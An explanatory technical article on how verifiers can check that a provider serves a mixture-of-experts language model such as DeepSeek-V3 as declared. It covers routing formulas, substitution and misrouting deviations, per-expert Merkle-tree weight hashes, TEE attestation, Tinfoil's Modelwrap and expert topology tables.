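# Checking that a deployed mixture-of-experts model runs as declared: weight hashes, topology disclosure and random spot checks

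## What would a check on a mixture-of-experts deployment have to prove?

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of input. Many recent large language models use this design because it lets developers add parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) without a matching rise in computation per token (a word or part of a word). The experts of a large model do not fit on one GPU, the type of processor that runs such models, so the provider (the party that runs the model and makes claims about it) spreads them over dozens or hundreds of GPUs.

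People outside the provider see only the model's output text. A customer may have paid for a named model at a stated numerical precision. A regulator may want to know that the public is getting the version it tested. Either can act as a verifier, the party that tests the provider's claims. The claims for a mixture-of-experts model, unlike those for other models, include that each token went to the experts the model itself selected.

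### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

DeepSeek-V3 is a good running example because its developer published both the design and the layout of the serving cluster in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model's successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keeps the same general structure but uses a different scoring function, and some of its early layers assign experts by a fixed function of the token's ID instead of a learned score.

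DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. The feed-forward part is a single ordinary network in the first three layers and a mixture-of-experts layer in the other 58. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight, and one shared expert, which processes every token. The model therefore has 14,848 routed experts. The published dimensions imply that each has about 44 million parameters and that together they hold about 97% of the model's 671 billion. Each token uses about 37 billion of these parameters.

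A token arrives at such a layer as a vector u of 7,168 numbers. The router, a small learned function, holds one vector eᵢ for each routed expert i and computes a score for every expert:

sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. To each score the router adds a bias bᵢ, which training has adjusted to steer tokens away from overloaded experts. It then selects the eight experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, within a limit on how many groups of experts one token may draw on. Each selected expert computes its own output Eᵢ(u) from the same vector, and the layer adds everything up:

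gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the scores s of the eight selected experts)

output = u + E_shared(u) + sum of gᵢ · Eᵢ(u) over the eight selected experts

The router adds the bias to each expert's score when it picks experts, but not when it computes the mixing weights gᵢ. Suppose a layer has three experts and each token uses two. The scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the biases are −0.2, 0 and +0.15. The sums are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.65, so the router picks the first and third experts, even though the second has a higher score than the third. The mixing weights are calculated from the original scores, which gives 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, and 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36. The selected experts and their mixing weights together make up the token's route at that layer.

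The declaration being checked has to be as detailed as the code, because a technical report can leave out details a verifier needs to recompute a route. According to *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm*, a documentation page for a load-balancing competition, DeepSeek's public inference code multiplies the mixing weights by a constant scaling factor that the formulas in the technical report omit. A verifier who worked from the report alone would get every weighted sum wrong.

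The numbers differ in other models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists 384 routed experts for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 128 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with eight used per token in both. It also lists 128 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with four used per token.

### Spreading the experts over many GPUs

Expert parallelism means placing different experts on different GPUs and sending tokens between them. DeepSeek's smallest deployment unit for reading prompts has 32 GPUs, each holding eight of a layer's 256 experts and a duplicate of one busy expert. The smallest unit for generating answers has 320 GPUs in 40 servers, or nodes. Each of these GPUs holds one expert per layer, and 64 of them hold duplicates and the shared expert.

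*MoE Routing Attestation Specification* (Ryan Fields, 2026), a proposal for auditing such models, divides the traffic at each layer into four phases. Each GPU first runs the router on its own share of the tokens. It then sends each token's vector to the GPUs that hold the selected experts. Those GPUs run their experts on the vectors they receive. Finally, they send the outputs back to the token's original GPU, which multiplies them by the mixing weights and adds them up. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes through this cycle 58 times, for a total of 464 routed-expert computations.

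The GPU that routes a token has the scores that determined where the token went, along with the mixing weights. It receives the expert's output over the network as a vector of 7,168 numbers, but without the remote expert's 44 million parameters it cannot distinguish the correct vector from a wrong one of plausible size. The expert's GPU computes that output from the expert's weights and the token's vector, but it does not have the scores, which stay on the routing GPU. Fields calls this the cross-GPU verification gap.

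One half of the gap is easier to close than the other. Every GPU routes some tokens, so every GPU has a copy of the router, and an expert receives the same vector that the router scored, apart from any rounding for transport. The expert's GPU could therefore score the vector again and check whether its expert belonged among the top eight, though serving the model doesn't require this repeated work. To check the expert's output, the routing GPU would need a copy of the remote expert's weights.

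In designs like DeepSeek-V3, a verifier that has only one expert's router weights and bias can check that expert's score, because a sigmoid score depends on one expert only. Fields argues that this shortcut also verifies the expert's selection, but whether a score of 0.6 is enough to enter the top eight depends on the other 255 scores. The mixing weight also depends on the scores of the other seven chosen experts.

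### Why the weights alone do not settle it

In a dense model, one without experts, every token passes through every weight. Fields concludes that certifying a dense model's weights also certifies each token's path, which is somewhat generous, since serving code can skip a layer in a dense model too. A mixture-of-experts model, however, normally skips most of its weights for each token. There are about 4 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose eight experts out of 256, and the layer will output a well-formed vector for any of them. Running the wrong eight experts, or only four, causes no error message.

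The router is part of the weights, so the weights and the input together determine the route a token should take, but several things outside the weights can change the route it actually takes. The number of experts per token is a software setting, and load-balancing code may redirect tokens. Some designs cap the number of tokens an expert accepts, so the treatment of one token depends on which other users' tokens share its batch, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR*, a paper on verifying the output of language models. Finite-precision arithmetic also makes two honest runs differ slightly, occasionally by enough to change which experts are selected. A usable check has to tolerate this benign divergence.

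The statement "this token was processed as declared" therefore breaks down into four claims for each layer:

1. The right weights are loaded. The experts, the router and the bias values in memory are those of the declared model, at the declared precision.
2. They sit where stated. If the provider has said that expert 17 is on a certain GPU, that GPU holds expert 17.
3. The router's choice was followed. The token's vector went to the experts that the declared router selects for it, to all of them and to no others.
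4. The right result came back. Each expert's GPU applied its weights to that vector, the output arrived unaltered, and the routing GPU combined the outputs with the correct mixing weights.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. A provider can load exact copies of all 14,848 experts and then set the software to use four per token. Routing can be correct while a faulty network link corrupts the returned vector. Fields notes that NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, delivers messages reliably and in order but adds no cryptographic integrity check. The second claim differs from the rest because an expert on the wrong machine still returns the right result if the software has its actual location. But a false location would lead the verifier to inspect the wrong GPU.

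All four claims take the incoming vector u as given. If layer 20 produced a wrong vector, layer 21 may process it exactly as declared and the final answer will still be wrong. Evidence about one layer supports a conclusion about the whole answer only if there is also evidence that each layer received the previous layer's output and that the first layer's input came from the user's prompt. The attention parts and the final step, in which the software picks an output token from the model's probabilities, need separate evidence.

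### The deviations to catch

Six ways a deployment can depart from its declaration recur in work on this problem. The table lists each with the part of the claim it makes false.

| Deviation | What happens | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | A smaller or older model answers under the declared name | 1 |
| Lower precision | The weights are in 4 bits, say, where the declaration gives 8 | 1 |
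| One altered expert | A single expert out of 14,848 carries changed weights | 1 |
| Fewer experts per token | The software picks the top four where the declaration gives eight | 3 |
| Overridden route | The token goes to experts outside the router's selection, for instance to less busy ones | 3 |
| Dropped tokens | A full expert turns the token away, and the token misses that expert's contribution | 3 |

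The first three are forms of substitution, in which the deployment serves different weights or a different precision from those declared. The last three are forms of misrouting, in which the model processes a token with only some of the experts the declared router selects, or with different ones.

Deviations from the declared model differ in motive and in how easy they are to detect. Using another model or a lower precision saves the provider money and affects every token, so a verifier has many chances to detect it. Cutting the number of experts used per token also saves money. Roughly 20 of DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters belong to routed experts, so going from eight to four would remove over a quarter of the parameters that each token uses. An altered expert saves no money and could result from a corrupted file or deliberate tampering. It affects only the tokens that the router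 sends to it. With perfectly even load, that would be one token in 32 at that layer, and a rarely chosen expert would process far fewer.

Some models drop tokens by design. The Switch Transformer, an earlier architecture from Google that sends each token to one expert, gives every expert a buffer of (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × a capacity factor. With 4,096 tokens, 128 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can take 40 tokens, and any further tokens sent to that expert skip its computation and go on to the next layer. The provider of such a model has deviated only if it drops more tokens than the declared settings would produce. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens in training or in use, so even one dropped token in that model is a deviation.

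Misrouting should be judged against the declared router, not the best possible route. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the two can be. They took hard mathematics problems that Qwen3-30B-A3B had solved correctly. This model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. At each token of a solution, they kept the model fixed and replaced the route at one layer with 32 alternative sets of eight experts, drawn from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probability that each route gave to the next token in the solution.

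For most tokens the choice of route hardly mattered. About 7% of tokens were "fragile", meaning that the alternative routes gave the correct token an average probability of one half or less. On these, at the final layer, the router's selection was the best of the 33 routes only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random pick. The best alternative raised the probability of the correct token from 40.2% to 60.6%. Some of this gap comes from taking the maximum, since the best of 33 equally good routes would also look better than any one of them by luck. But Yoon and colleagues also found that retraining only the final-layer router, under 0.001% of the model's parameters, shifted the model's success rates on competition mathematics, which is harder to attribute to luck.

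A provider might therefore improve a model by overriding its router. The verifier should still flag the override, because the provider is not running the computation it declared, and any earlier tests of the declared model no longer apply to what users receive. Even a perfect match with the declared router proves nothing about the quality of the answer, and Fields says explicitly that knowing which experts handled a token does not show whether the output is safe or truthful.

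### Two cases from 2025

Deviations in serving can take weeks to find, even when nobody is cheating. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in serving its Claude models in August and September of that year. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different context length. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine load-balancing change. On 25 August, a misconfiguration began to raise the probability of tokens that should almost never appear, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. On the same day, a code change exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

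In the post, "routing" means assigning requests to servers, and "top-k" is a step in choosing output words; neither has to do with experts. The case is relevant to verification because the problems were hard to detect. Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial deployments to small groups did not catch the degradation that users were complaining about, in part because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. One of the bugs came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

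The second case is Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, publishes the weights, and many other vendors sell access to the model. Moonshot AI wrote in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that performance varied between vendors and that users had no easy way to check it. The company released a benchmark of tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. Karvonen and colleagues call the benchmark's statistics coarse and report that some vendors reached only 61 to 72% similarity to the reference implementation on them.

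Bad faith is only one possible explanation for the anomalous scores. Moonshot AI's follow-up, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traced a significant portion of them to users or vendors using the wrong settings for choosing output tokens, though it also found widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and third-party ones. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of the open-source serving engine vLLM, gives an example from the vendor's side. Its author's first good-faith attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM did much worse than Moonshot's own endpoints, which had each completed well over a thousand tool calls without a formatting error.

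Neither company reported tokens going to the wrong experts, so the two cases are evidence about serving in general rather than misrouting. They do show the limits of judging a deployment by its answers. A low benchmark score shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, and a normal score doesn't rule out deviations too small or too rare to change the average. The measures that follow check the computation instead.

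### The three measures and where they come from

In a specification dated February 2026, Fields states that no existing serving framework has a built-in cryptographic proof that a specific expert ran on a specific token. He names Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed-MoE and FairSeq but does not mention vLLM or SGLang, two engines that Moonshot works with to fix serving faults. In place of such a proof, he proposes combining weight hashes, topology disclosure and sampled spot checks, which he calls the "closest achievable approximation on current hardware".

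A hash is a short digest that a fixed public procedure computes from any amount of data. SHA-256, the procedure that Fields names, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing one bit of the data changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same digest. Each GPU can hash the expert weights it holds, and the verifier can compare the result with the hash of the declared model. A digest published in advance also acts as a commitment, which lets the provider keep the data private for now but prevents it from later presenting different data as the original.

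Topology disclosure means declaring which GPU and node hold each copy of each expert. A spot check recomputes a randomly chosen part of the work and compares the results. In the version Fields describes, the serving system repeats an expert's computation on the routing GPU, using a copy of that expert's weights, and checks whether the output matches what the expert's GPU sent back.

All three depend on someone believing the machines' reports. Attestation is signed evidence, given to a verifier, about what a machine has loaded or run. The strongest signatures come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that can sign a statement of the code it started with. NVIDIA's H100 GPU offers one. Fields lists TEEs as a further mitigation but thinks they narrow the cross-GPU gap without closing it, because each GPU's TEE attests only to its own local work.

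The specification deserves caution as a source. One author wrote and self-published it as number 14 in a family of 45 documents with patent claims attached. Four of its sections, including those on log formats and performance benchmarks, appear only as summaries of a "private version". Its overhead figures are estimates, and the public text contains no measurements from which to derive them. For example, it gives a throughput loss of under 5% for logging a sample of routes and 30 to 40% for making routing fully reproducible.

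Fields's technical sections also contain errors. His formula for DeepSeek-V3 puts the bias inside the sigmoid, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* adds it after the sigmoid, and only to select experts. A verifier who coded Fields's version would compute the wrong mixing weights and sometimes the wrong experts, and would accuse honest providers. His count of the possible expert sets is too low by a factor of about nine, which has no practical consequence. He also warns that two ways of computing the mixing weights in Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, can give different results, but they are algebraically equivalent and differ only through rounding.

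None of this undermines the basic proposal, since hashing, disclosure and recomputation are sound ideas that do not depend on Fields's formulas. The bigger problem is that the public text gives few details on how to carry them out. It has four numbered requirements for topology disclosure. Per-GPU weight hashes appear in the summary of the middle conformance level but have no numbered requirement of their own. The single paragraph on spot checks gives neither a sampling rate nor a rule for deciding when two outputs match, and it leaves the serving system to check itself.

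## What does a matching weight hash establish?

Fields concludes that if the weight hash from a GPU matches that of the declared model, nobody has corrupted or substituted the experts on that GPU. But a hash describes only the bytes that went into it at the moment of hashing, so this conclusion depends on which bytes those were, what happened to them afterwards, and whether the verifier can trust the software that computed the hash.

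### One hash for the model or one for each expert

Hash functions such as SHA-256 read a file in order, combining each block of data with the result for the previous block. The final result is the digest. A single digest for a whole model is easy to publish, but it works poorly for a mixture-of-experts deployment. No GPU holds the entire model, so none can compute the digest on its own. A mismatch also can't be used to locate the difference, because one altered expert changes the digest as thoroughly as a different model would.

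A Merkle tree solves both problems. The provider hashes each expert separately, then hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. For four experts A, B, C and D, with ‖ meaning "followed by", the computation is:

h_AB = H(H(A) ‖ H(B))

h_CD = H(H(C) ‖ H(D))

root = H(h_AB ‖ h_CD)

Suppose the verifier has the published root and wants to check expert C. It needs C's weights, H(D) and h_AB. It hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get h_CD, combines that with h_AB, and compares the outcome with the root. H(D) and h_AB are called sibling hashes, and there is one for each level of the tree.

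DeepSeek-V3 has 58 × 256 = 14,848 routed experts, so a binary hash tree with one leaf per expert needs a depth of 14, which gives 16,384 leaves. Proving that one expert of about 44 million parameters belongs to the committed model takes 14 sibling hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The proof size grows with the logarithm of the number of leaves, as *TensorCommitments* (2026) sets out in a comparison of tree structures, so a model with twice as many experts would need just one more hash. The commitment should also cover the routers, biases, shared experts and attention parts, which fit easily in the 1,536 spare leaves.

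With this tree, each GPU can be checked separately. A GPU that holds one expert in each of the 58 layers needs about 26 kilobytes of sibling hashes to show that all 58 experts belong to the model. Separate digests also help when a model changes. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on hashing models inside GPUs, computes a digest for every layer, so an auditor can confirm that fine-tuning changed some layers and left the others unchanged.

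The tree also has to record each expert's position. If experts 17 and 18 of one layer swapped weights, the deployment would still contain all 14,848 correct experts, but tokens routed to expert 17 would be processed with expert 18's weights. An unordered list of hashes would not reveal the swap. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for verifying AI training, hashes each item's index together with its contents. For a mixture-of-experts model, the index would be the layer and expert number.

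### The moment of hashing

The developer publishes the weights as files, the provider copies the files to its disks, and the serving software loads the weights into GPU memory, often in a different arrangement. Someone can hash the weights at any of these points.

A hash of the published files identifies what the developer released, but doesn't show whether the files change later. Gan and Ghodsi consider attackers who alter a model in transit, on the hosting website, or on the user's storage. Hashing the provider's copy detects these changes, but the file can still change between the check and the moment the serving software opens it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader that prevents this by reading the files into memory, hashing the bytes there, and building the model from those same bytes without rereading the disk. The loader also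 requires the set of file names to match an approved manifest, so a missing or extra file stops the load.

Hashing the weights in GPU memory checks them closest to the computation itself, but serving software scatters a model's tensors, the arrays that hold its weights, across that memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three methods: copying all the tensors into one continuous block, hashing each layer separately, and hashing the tensors in place with a table of their addresses. Copying doubles the memory required. The in-place method was the fastest in most settings, at 11 to 269 times the speed of hashing on an ordinary processor. Their largest model had only 1.6 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU, but the hashing of a larger model can be divided among its GPUs. In DeepSeek's 320-GPU unit, most GPUs hold about 58 routed experts, or 2.6 billion parameters, which is not far from the size of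 that model.

A matching hash of the weights in GPU memory still only shows which weights were there when the hash was computed. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the digest in every later signed statement. This adds almost no overhead per answer, but it assumes that nothing rewrites the weights after startup.

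What a match establishes also depends on whether the hashed bytes stay in GPU memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a method for models that exceed a GPU's memory. It loads one chunk, hashes it, frees the memory, loads the next, and then builds a Merkle tree from the chunk hashes. A match shows that the stored model is intact. But the GPU never holds the whole model at once, so the result is closer to a file check than to evidence about a running service.

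A matching hash doesn't help if the provider can make up the answer. The root hash of an open model is public, so a dishonest provider can have its software print it. The verifier might ask for a randomly chosen expert along with its 14 sibling hashes, but a provider that keeps the genuine files on disk can answer every such request while its GPUs run a cheaper model. Mixing a fresh random number into the hash stops the provider from reusing old answers, but the provider can still hash the genuine files again. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the check is honest. This assumption is reasonable when a company checks its own download for tampering, but not when a customer doubts the company.

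The verifier therefore needs a reason to trust the program that reports the hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) sketches how this could work for a language model behind an open-source server. The TEE's signed evidence includes hashes of the server software, which the verifier compares with hashes of the public code. The server then hashes the weights it loads and adds the result to the signed evidence. The verifier can trust the weight hash because it has checked the code that computed it.

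That trust rests on the hardware, and every GPU in the deployment would need similar evidence. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracts the signing keys of current TEE platforms with equipment costing under a thousand dollars. The attack requires physical access to the machines, which a provider has if it hosts its own.

### Modelwrap: a check on every disk read

Tinfoil, a company that serves models inside TEEs, has built a working version of this chain for the step between disk and server. Tinfoil (2026) describes it in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. The problem it addresses is that a TEE measures the machine's state at launch, while the weights arrive from disk afterwards. The company's tool, Modelwrap, puts a commitment to the weights into the launch state and leaves the operating system to enforce it:

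1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model, checks the files against the checksums of the hosting site Hugging Face, and packs them into a read-only disk image.
2. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes, builds a Merkle tree over them, and outputs the root hash.
3. Tinfoil places the root hash in the kernel command line, the settings that the operating system receives at startup. The TEE includes these settings in its signed measurement.
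4. When the serving software reads the weights, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes each block and checks it against the root. If a block doesn't match, the read fails and the software never receives the data.

The serving software needs no modification. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system files.

The performance figures come from the vendor, Tinfoil, which tested three models. It reports that the hash tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, which is consistent with storing a 32-byte hash for every 4,096 bytes (0.78%). Building the image took 5 seconds for a 549-megabyte model and 13 minutes 25 seconds for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2, and the provider has to do it only once per model. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer with verification when every block had to come from the disk. Tinfoil expects a newer Linux version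 to improve these reads by roughly 35%.

Once the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it doesn't slow the model's answers, but it also provides no direct evidence of what happens after loading. Modelwrap does not check whether the GPU still holds the same values an hour later, or whether the server applied them as declared. For this, the verifier has to rely on the measured software and the hardware that isolates it. The hash tree's leaves are disk blocks rather than experts, so a match confirms the whole image but doesn't identify which GPU received expert 17. To show that, a provider would also need a per-expert manifest.

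### What the weight files leave out

Settings such as the number of experts per token, the limit on expert groups and the scaling factor for the mixing weights are usually set in a small configuration file or a launch option. If the hash covers only the large weight files, a provider can change these settings without changing the hash. Modelwrap includes the configuration files in its image, which helps. But a launch option may override them, so the verifier also needs a measurement of the launch settings.

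The selection biases are easy to overlook because there is only one number per routed expert. In the earlier example with three experts, the router chose the first and third. If someone changes the last bias from +0.15 to zero, the sums become 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the router chooses the first and second, even though the experts and router vectors are unchanged. Fields proposes hashing the bias values and binding the hash to the model's identity. The biases stay fixed after training, so an honest provider has no reason to alter them. If they are stored in the weight files, a file hash covers the values that are loaded, but not any changes load-balancing code later makes in memory.

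The routing code is also outside the weights. It sets the order of operations, the rule for ties between experts, and any redirection of tokens away from busy GPUs. Fields would have providers declare the numerical precision of four stages: the router's multiplication, its scoring function, the selection of experts, and the experts' own computation. A hash of the source code would fix most of these choices, provided the verifier knows the machine runs that code.

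Conversion during loading creates the largest loophole for a provider that wants to save money. Serving software can read 8-bit weights and convert them to 4 bits on the way into GPU memory. The published hash still matches and every disk read passes, but the GPU holds a different model from the declared one. To catch this, the verifier needs either a hash of the bytes in GPU memory or a trustworthy record of the launch settings.

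### Quantized and resharded copies

An honest copy can also fail the comparison. Quantization, the conversion of weights to a format with fewer bits, changes practically every byte. One DeepSeek-V3 expert takes up about 88 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 22 megabytes at 4 bits. A plain hash comparison can't distinguish a careful 4-bit copy from an unrelated model.

This strictness is also useful because an 8-bit version of a model is hard to tell from the original by its text alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing.

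Resharding, or dividing the same weights differently among files or GPUs, causes hash mismatches without changing any of their values. A model saved in 100 files has different file hashes from the same model saved in 200. Hashing each named tensor in a standard format, whatever file it comes from, removes that difference. Tensor hashes still won't match when two GPUs each hold half of an expert, because neither half has the hash of the whole. Serving software may also cause mismatches by joining or rearranging matrices to make them faster to read.

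A manifest of accepted conversions can deal with both problems. In place of one reference hash, the developer or regulator signs a list of permitted copies and states how each one follows from the release. Such a list might look like this:

| Accepted copy | How it follows from the release | What the verifier compares |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 bits | No conversion | Root hash over the released experts |
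| 4-bit copy | A named version of a conversion program, with its settings | Root hash over the converted experts |
| Original, two GPUs per expert | Each matrix cut at a stated row or column | Two hashes per expert in place of one |

Anyone who has the original weights can rerun the conversion and check that its output has the listed hash, as long as the program produces the same bytes every time. If it doesn't, or if the weights are secret, a TEE could run the conversion and sign the hashes of the input, the settings and the output. Imamura describes this arrangement, called an attestable build, for compiling source code, and it should also work for converting 8-bit weights to 4-bit.

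Smaller leaves in the hash tree would reduce the number of entries. At one byte per parameter, an expert divides into 5,376 blocks of 8,192 bytes, and splitting the expert at a block boundary leaves every block's hash unchanged. However, a proof for one block needs 27 sibling hashes, compared with 14 for an expert hashed as a single leaf.

Someone other than the provider should decide what goes on the list, because the provider could otherwise add any cheap copy it liked. A copy is listed when someone with the authority to do so agrees to treat it as the declared model, ideally after testing it. Listing does not guarantee that the copy performs as well as the original.

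### Open weights and secret weights

With open weights, the verifier does not have to take the reference hash from the provider. Anyone can download the same version of the model, run Modelwrap or a similar tool, and compare the resulting root with the one in the signed evidence. A match ties the deployment to a model that outsiders can examine, test and run. The practical obstacle is agreeing on the reference hash. Cai and colleagues point out that such verification requires some mechanism for distributing or verifying model hashes.

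When weights are secret, the developer supplies both the model and the reference hash. Cai and colleagues treat the name of such a model as an alias for particular weights, and a user can confirm only that the name always comes with the same hash. Imamura writes that the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running". A company could give a small model an impressive name, publish that model's hash, and pass every later comparison.

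A matching hash is still useful because it shows that the weights haven't changed. A customer who validated a medical application in March can check in September whether the model still has the same weights. A regulator that obtained the hash from the machine it tested can tell whether the public gets the same weights. With a per-expert hash tree, the developer can also show that an update changed only three of the 14,848 experts. An outsider can't use a hash to repeat any of the model's computation, because that requires the weights themselves.

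Imamura's main proposal would link a secret model's hash to test results. A publicly inspectable program inside a TEE would run a test on the weights, such as a benchmark of resistance to malicious prompts, and sign the score together with the weight hash. Users who later see that hash would know what the weights scored without seeing the weights themselves. Imamura has so far demonstrated the idea only on Python code, with a syntax check and a security scanner, and not on a language model. A developer could run many tests and publish only the favorable results, so Imamura recommends that whoever relies on the results specify the tests in advance.

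### Experts that are supposed to be absent

Sometimes the important claim is that a deployment lacks certain weights. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present a method for concentrating hazardous knowledge in experts that a developer can remove. They add eight new experts to every mixture-of-experts layer and train the model to send hazardous material, such as text on biological weapons, mainly to those experts. The developer keeps the full model for authorized users and deletes the new experts and their router entries from the public version.

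On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before further training, the full model correctly answered 80.8% of the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Without the added experts, but with every other parameter the same, it answered 32.4% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

A per-expert manifest handles part of this verification problem well. The model has 40 layers with 256 original experts each, so the public version should contain 10,240 routed experts and the full version 10,560, which gives them different root hashes. If a trusted loader accepts every file on the public manifest and rejects all others, the verifier learns that the checked machines loaded the public version. The loader must reject other files because the hash of the 10,240 permitted experts would be the same even if the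 other 320 were elsewhere in memory.

A provider can also switch the hazardous experts off without deleting them. The routing code sets their scores to minus infinity before selection, so the router never picks them. Jin and colleagues found that a masked model scored within one standard error of a model with the experts removed, wherever they measured both. A masked deployment of the full model therefore behaves like the public version but has the full model's weight hash, and a small change to the routing code would bring the hazardous experts back. A regulator concerned about this should require deletion and check for the public root hash.

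A matching hash cannot show that the removed experts are absent from other machines. The developer deliberately keeps them, and restoring them to the public model raises its score from 32.4% back to 80.8%. They make up about 3% of the full model's routed experts, so a copy is easy to store. If the provider ran the full model on an undeclared server, every hash on the checked machines would still match. To rule that out, the regulator would need to know that the list of machines was complete and that no user's request went to a machine outside it.

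## What does disclosing the location of each expert add?

A matching hash for expert 17 shows that the right weights were in some GPU's memory, but not that the tokens meant for expert 17 went to that GPU. Topology disclosure links the two by stating which GPU holds each expert. Serving software already keeps a lookup table of these locations because it needs one to deliver tokens.

### The expert assignment table

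Fields would require a table with one row for each copy of each expert, giving the expert's number, the identities of its GPU and node, and a flag that marks duplicates. The table's version number would go up with every change. The provider would have to include the table in the same Merkle tree as the signed evidence about its hardware, so that it couldn't quietly substitute another table later.

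These columns are not quite enough. Fields numbers the experts within a layer, so in DeepSeek-V3 "expert 17" could mean any of 58 sets of weights. A yes-or-no flag also can't separate a second copy from a third, and NVIDIA's *Expert Parallelism Load Balancer (EPLB) in SGLang* mentions that a popular expert may have several duplicates. With both problems fixed, part of the table might look like this:

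| Layer | Expert | Copy | GPU | Node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 1 | 41 | 6 |
| 20 | 17 | 2 | 290 | 37 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 | 42 | 6 |

DeepSeek's 320-GPU unit would need 18,560 rows, 320 for each of the 58 layers, which fit in less than a megabyte.

The GPU column should contain an identity that the provider can't make up. NVIDIA's H100 has one, as Fields explains in *The Model State Attestation Framework* (2026). Each chip has its own private key burned into its fuses. In the H100's confidential-computing mode, the GPU signs a report on its identity, firmware and configuration, and a verifier can check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate authority. Since each key belongs to one chip, a provider can't pass off reports from one compliant GPU as reports from all 320. But the report describes the device and not the experts in its memory, so trusted software still has to add the table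 and the weight hashes. Fields also lists nothing in the report that identifies the server around the GPU, so the node column needs separate evidence.

### What a verifier can check with it

With the table and the developer's list of per-expert hashes, a verifier can do the following:

1. Confirm that each of the 14,848 routed experts has at least one row.
2. Work out which hashes each GPU should report, and compare them with the ones it does report. A mismatch then points to a particular expert on a particular device.
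3. Compare all copies of an expert with each other. Without a list of copies, a provider could keep an exact one for inspection and send most of the traffic to a 4-bit duplicate.
4. Trace a sampled token. If the record for that token shows expert 17 at layer 20, the table gives the GPUs where the computation could have taken place.

In the example above, the trace ends at two GPUs because expert 17 has two copies. The log entry that Fields describes for a sampled token includes the layer, the selected experts and their mixing weights, but not which copy was used or the version of the table. The log would need both for the trace to end at one GPU.

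The checks also assume that the provider disclosed the table its software uses. If the published table is correct but the software's own lookup sends expert 17's tokens to expert 18's place in memory, every hash still matches. The measured serving software should therefore sign the lookup table from its own memory, so that the verifier doesn't have to rely on a separate document.

The table also lists the machines in use, though it can't show that the list is complete. Output volume offers a rough test for undeclared servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a DeepSeek layout with two routed experts per GPU and 32 duplicates, which implies 144 GPUs. It gives an average of 1,850 output tokens per second for each GPU, or about 266,000 in total. A provider that declared only those machines and sold far more output than that would have to be using others.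 Selling less would prove nothing, since the spare capacity could be idle.

### Groups of experts and groups of machines

DeepSeek-V3's router does not choose freely among all 256 experts in a layer. It divides them into eight groups of 32, ranks the groups, and picks the token's eight experts from the best four groups. A smaller case shows how this can exclude the highest-scoring expert. Take four groups of two experts, with no biases, and let each token use two experts from at most two groups:

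| Group | Scores | Sum | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | No |
| B | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.10 | Yes |
| C | 0.55, 0.52 | 1.07 | Yes |
| D | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.50 | No |

The router selects the experts with scores of 0.6 and 0.55. It passes over the expert with 0.9 because the only other expert at that location has a low score. A verifier who checked only for the highest scores would expect the experts with 0.9 and 0.6, and would wrongly report misrouting.

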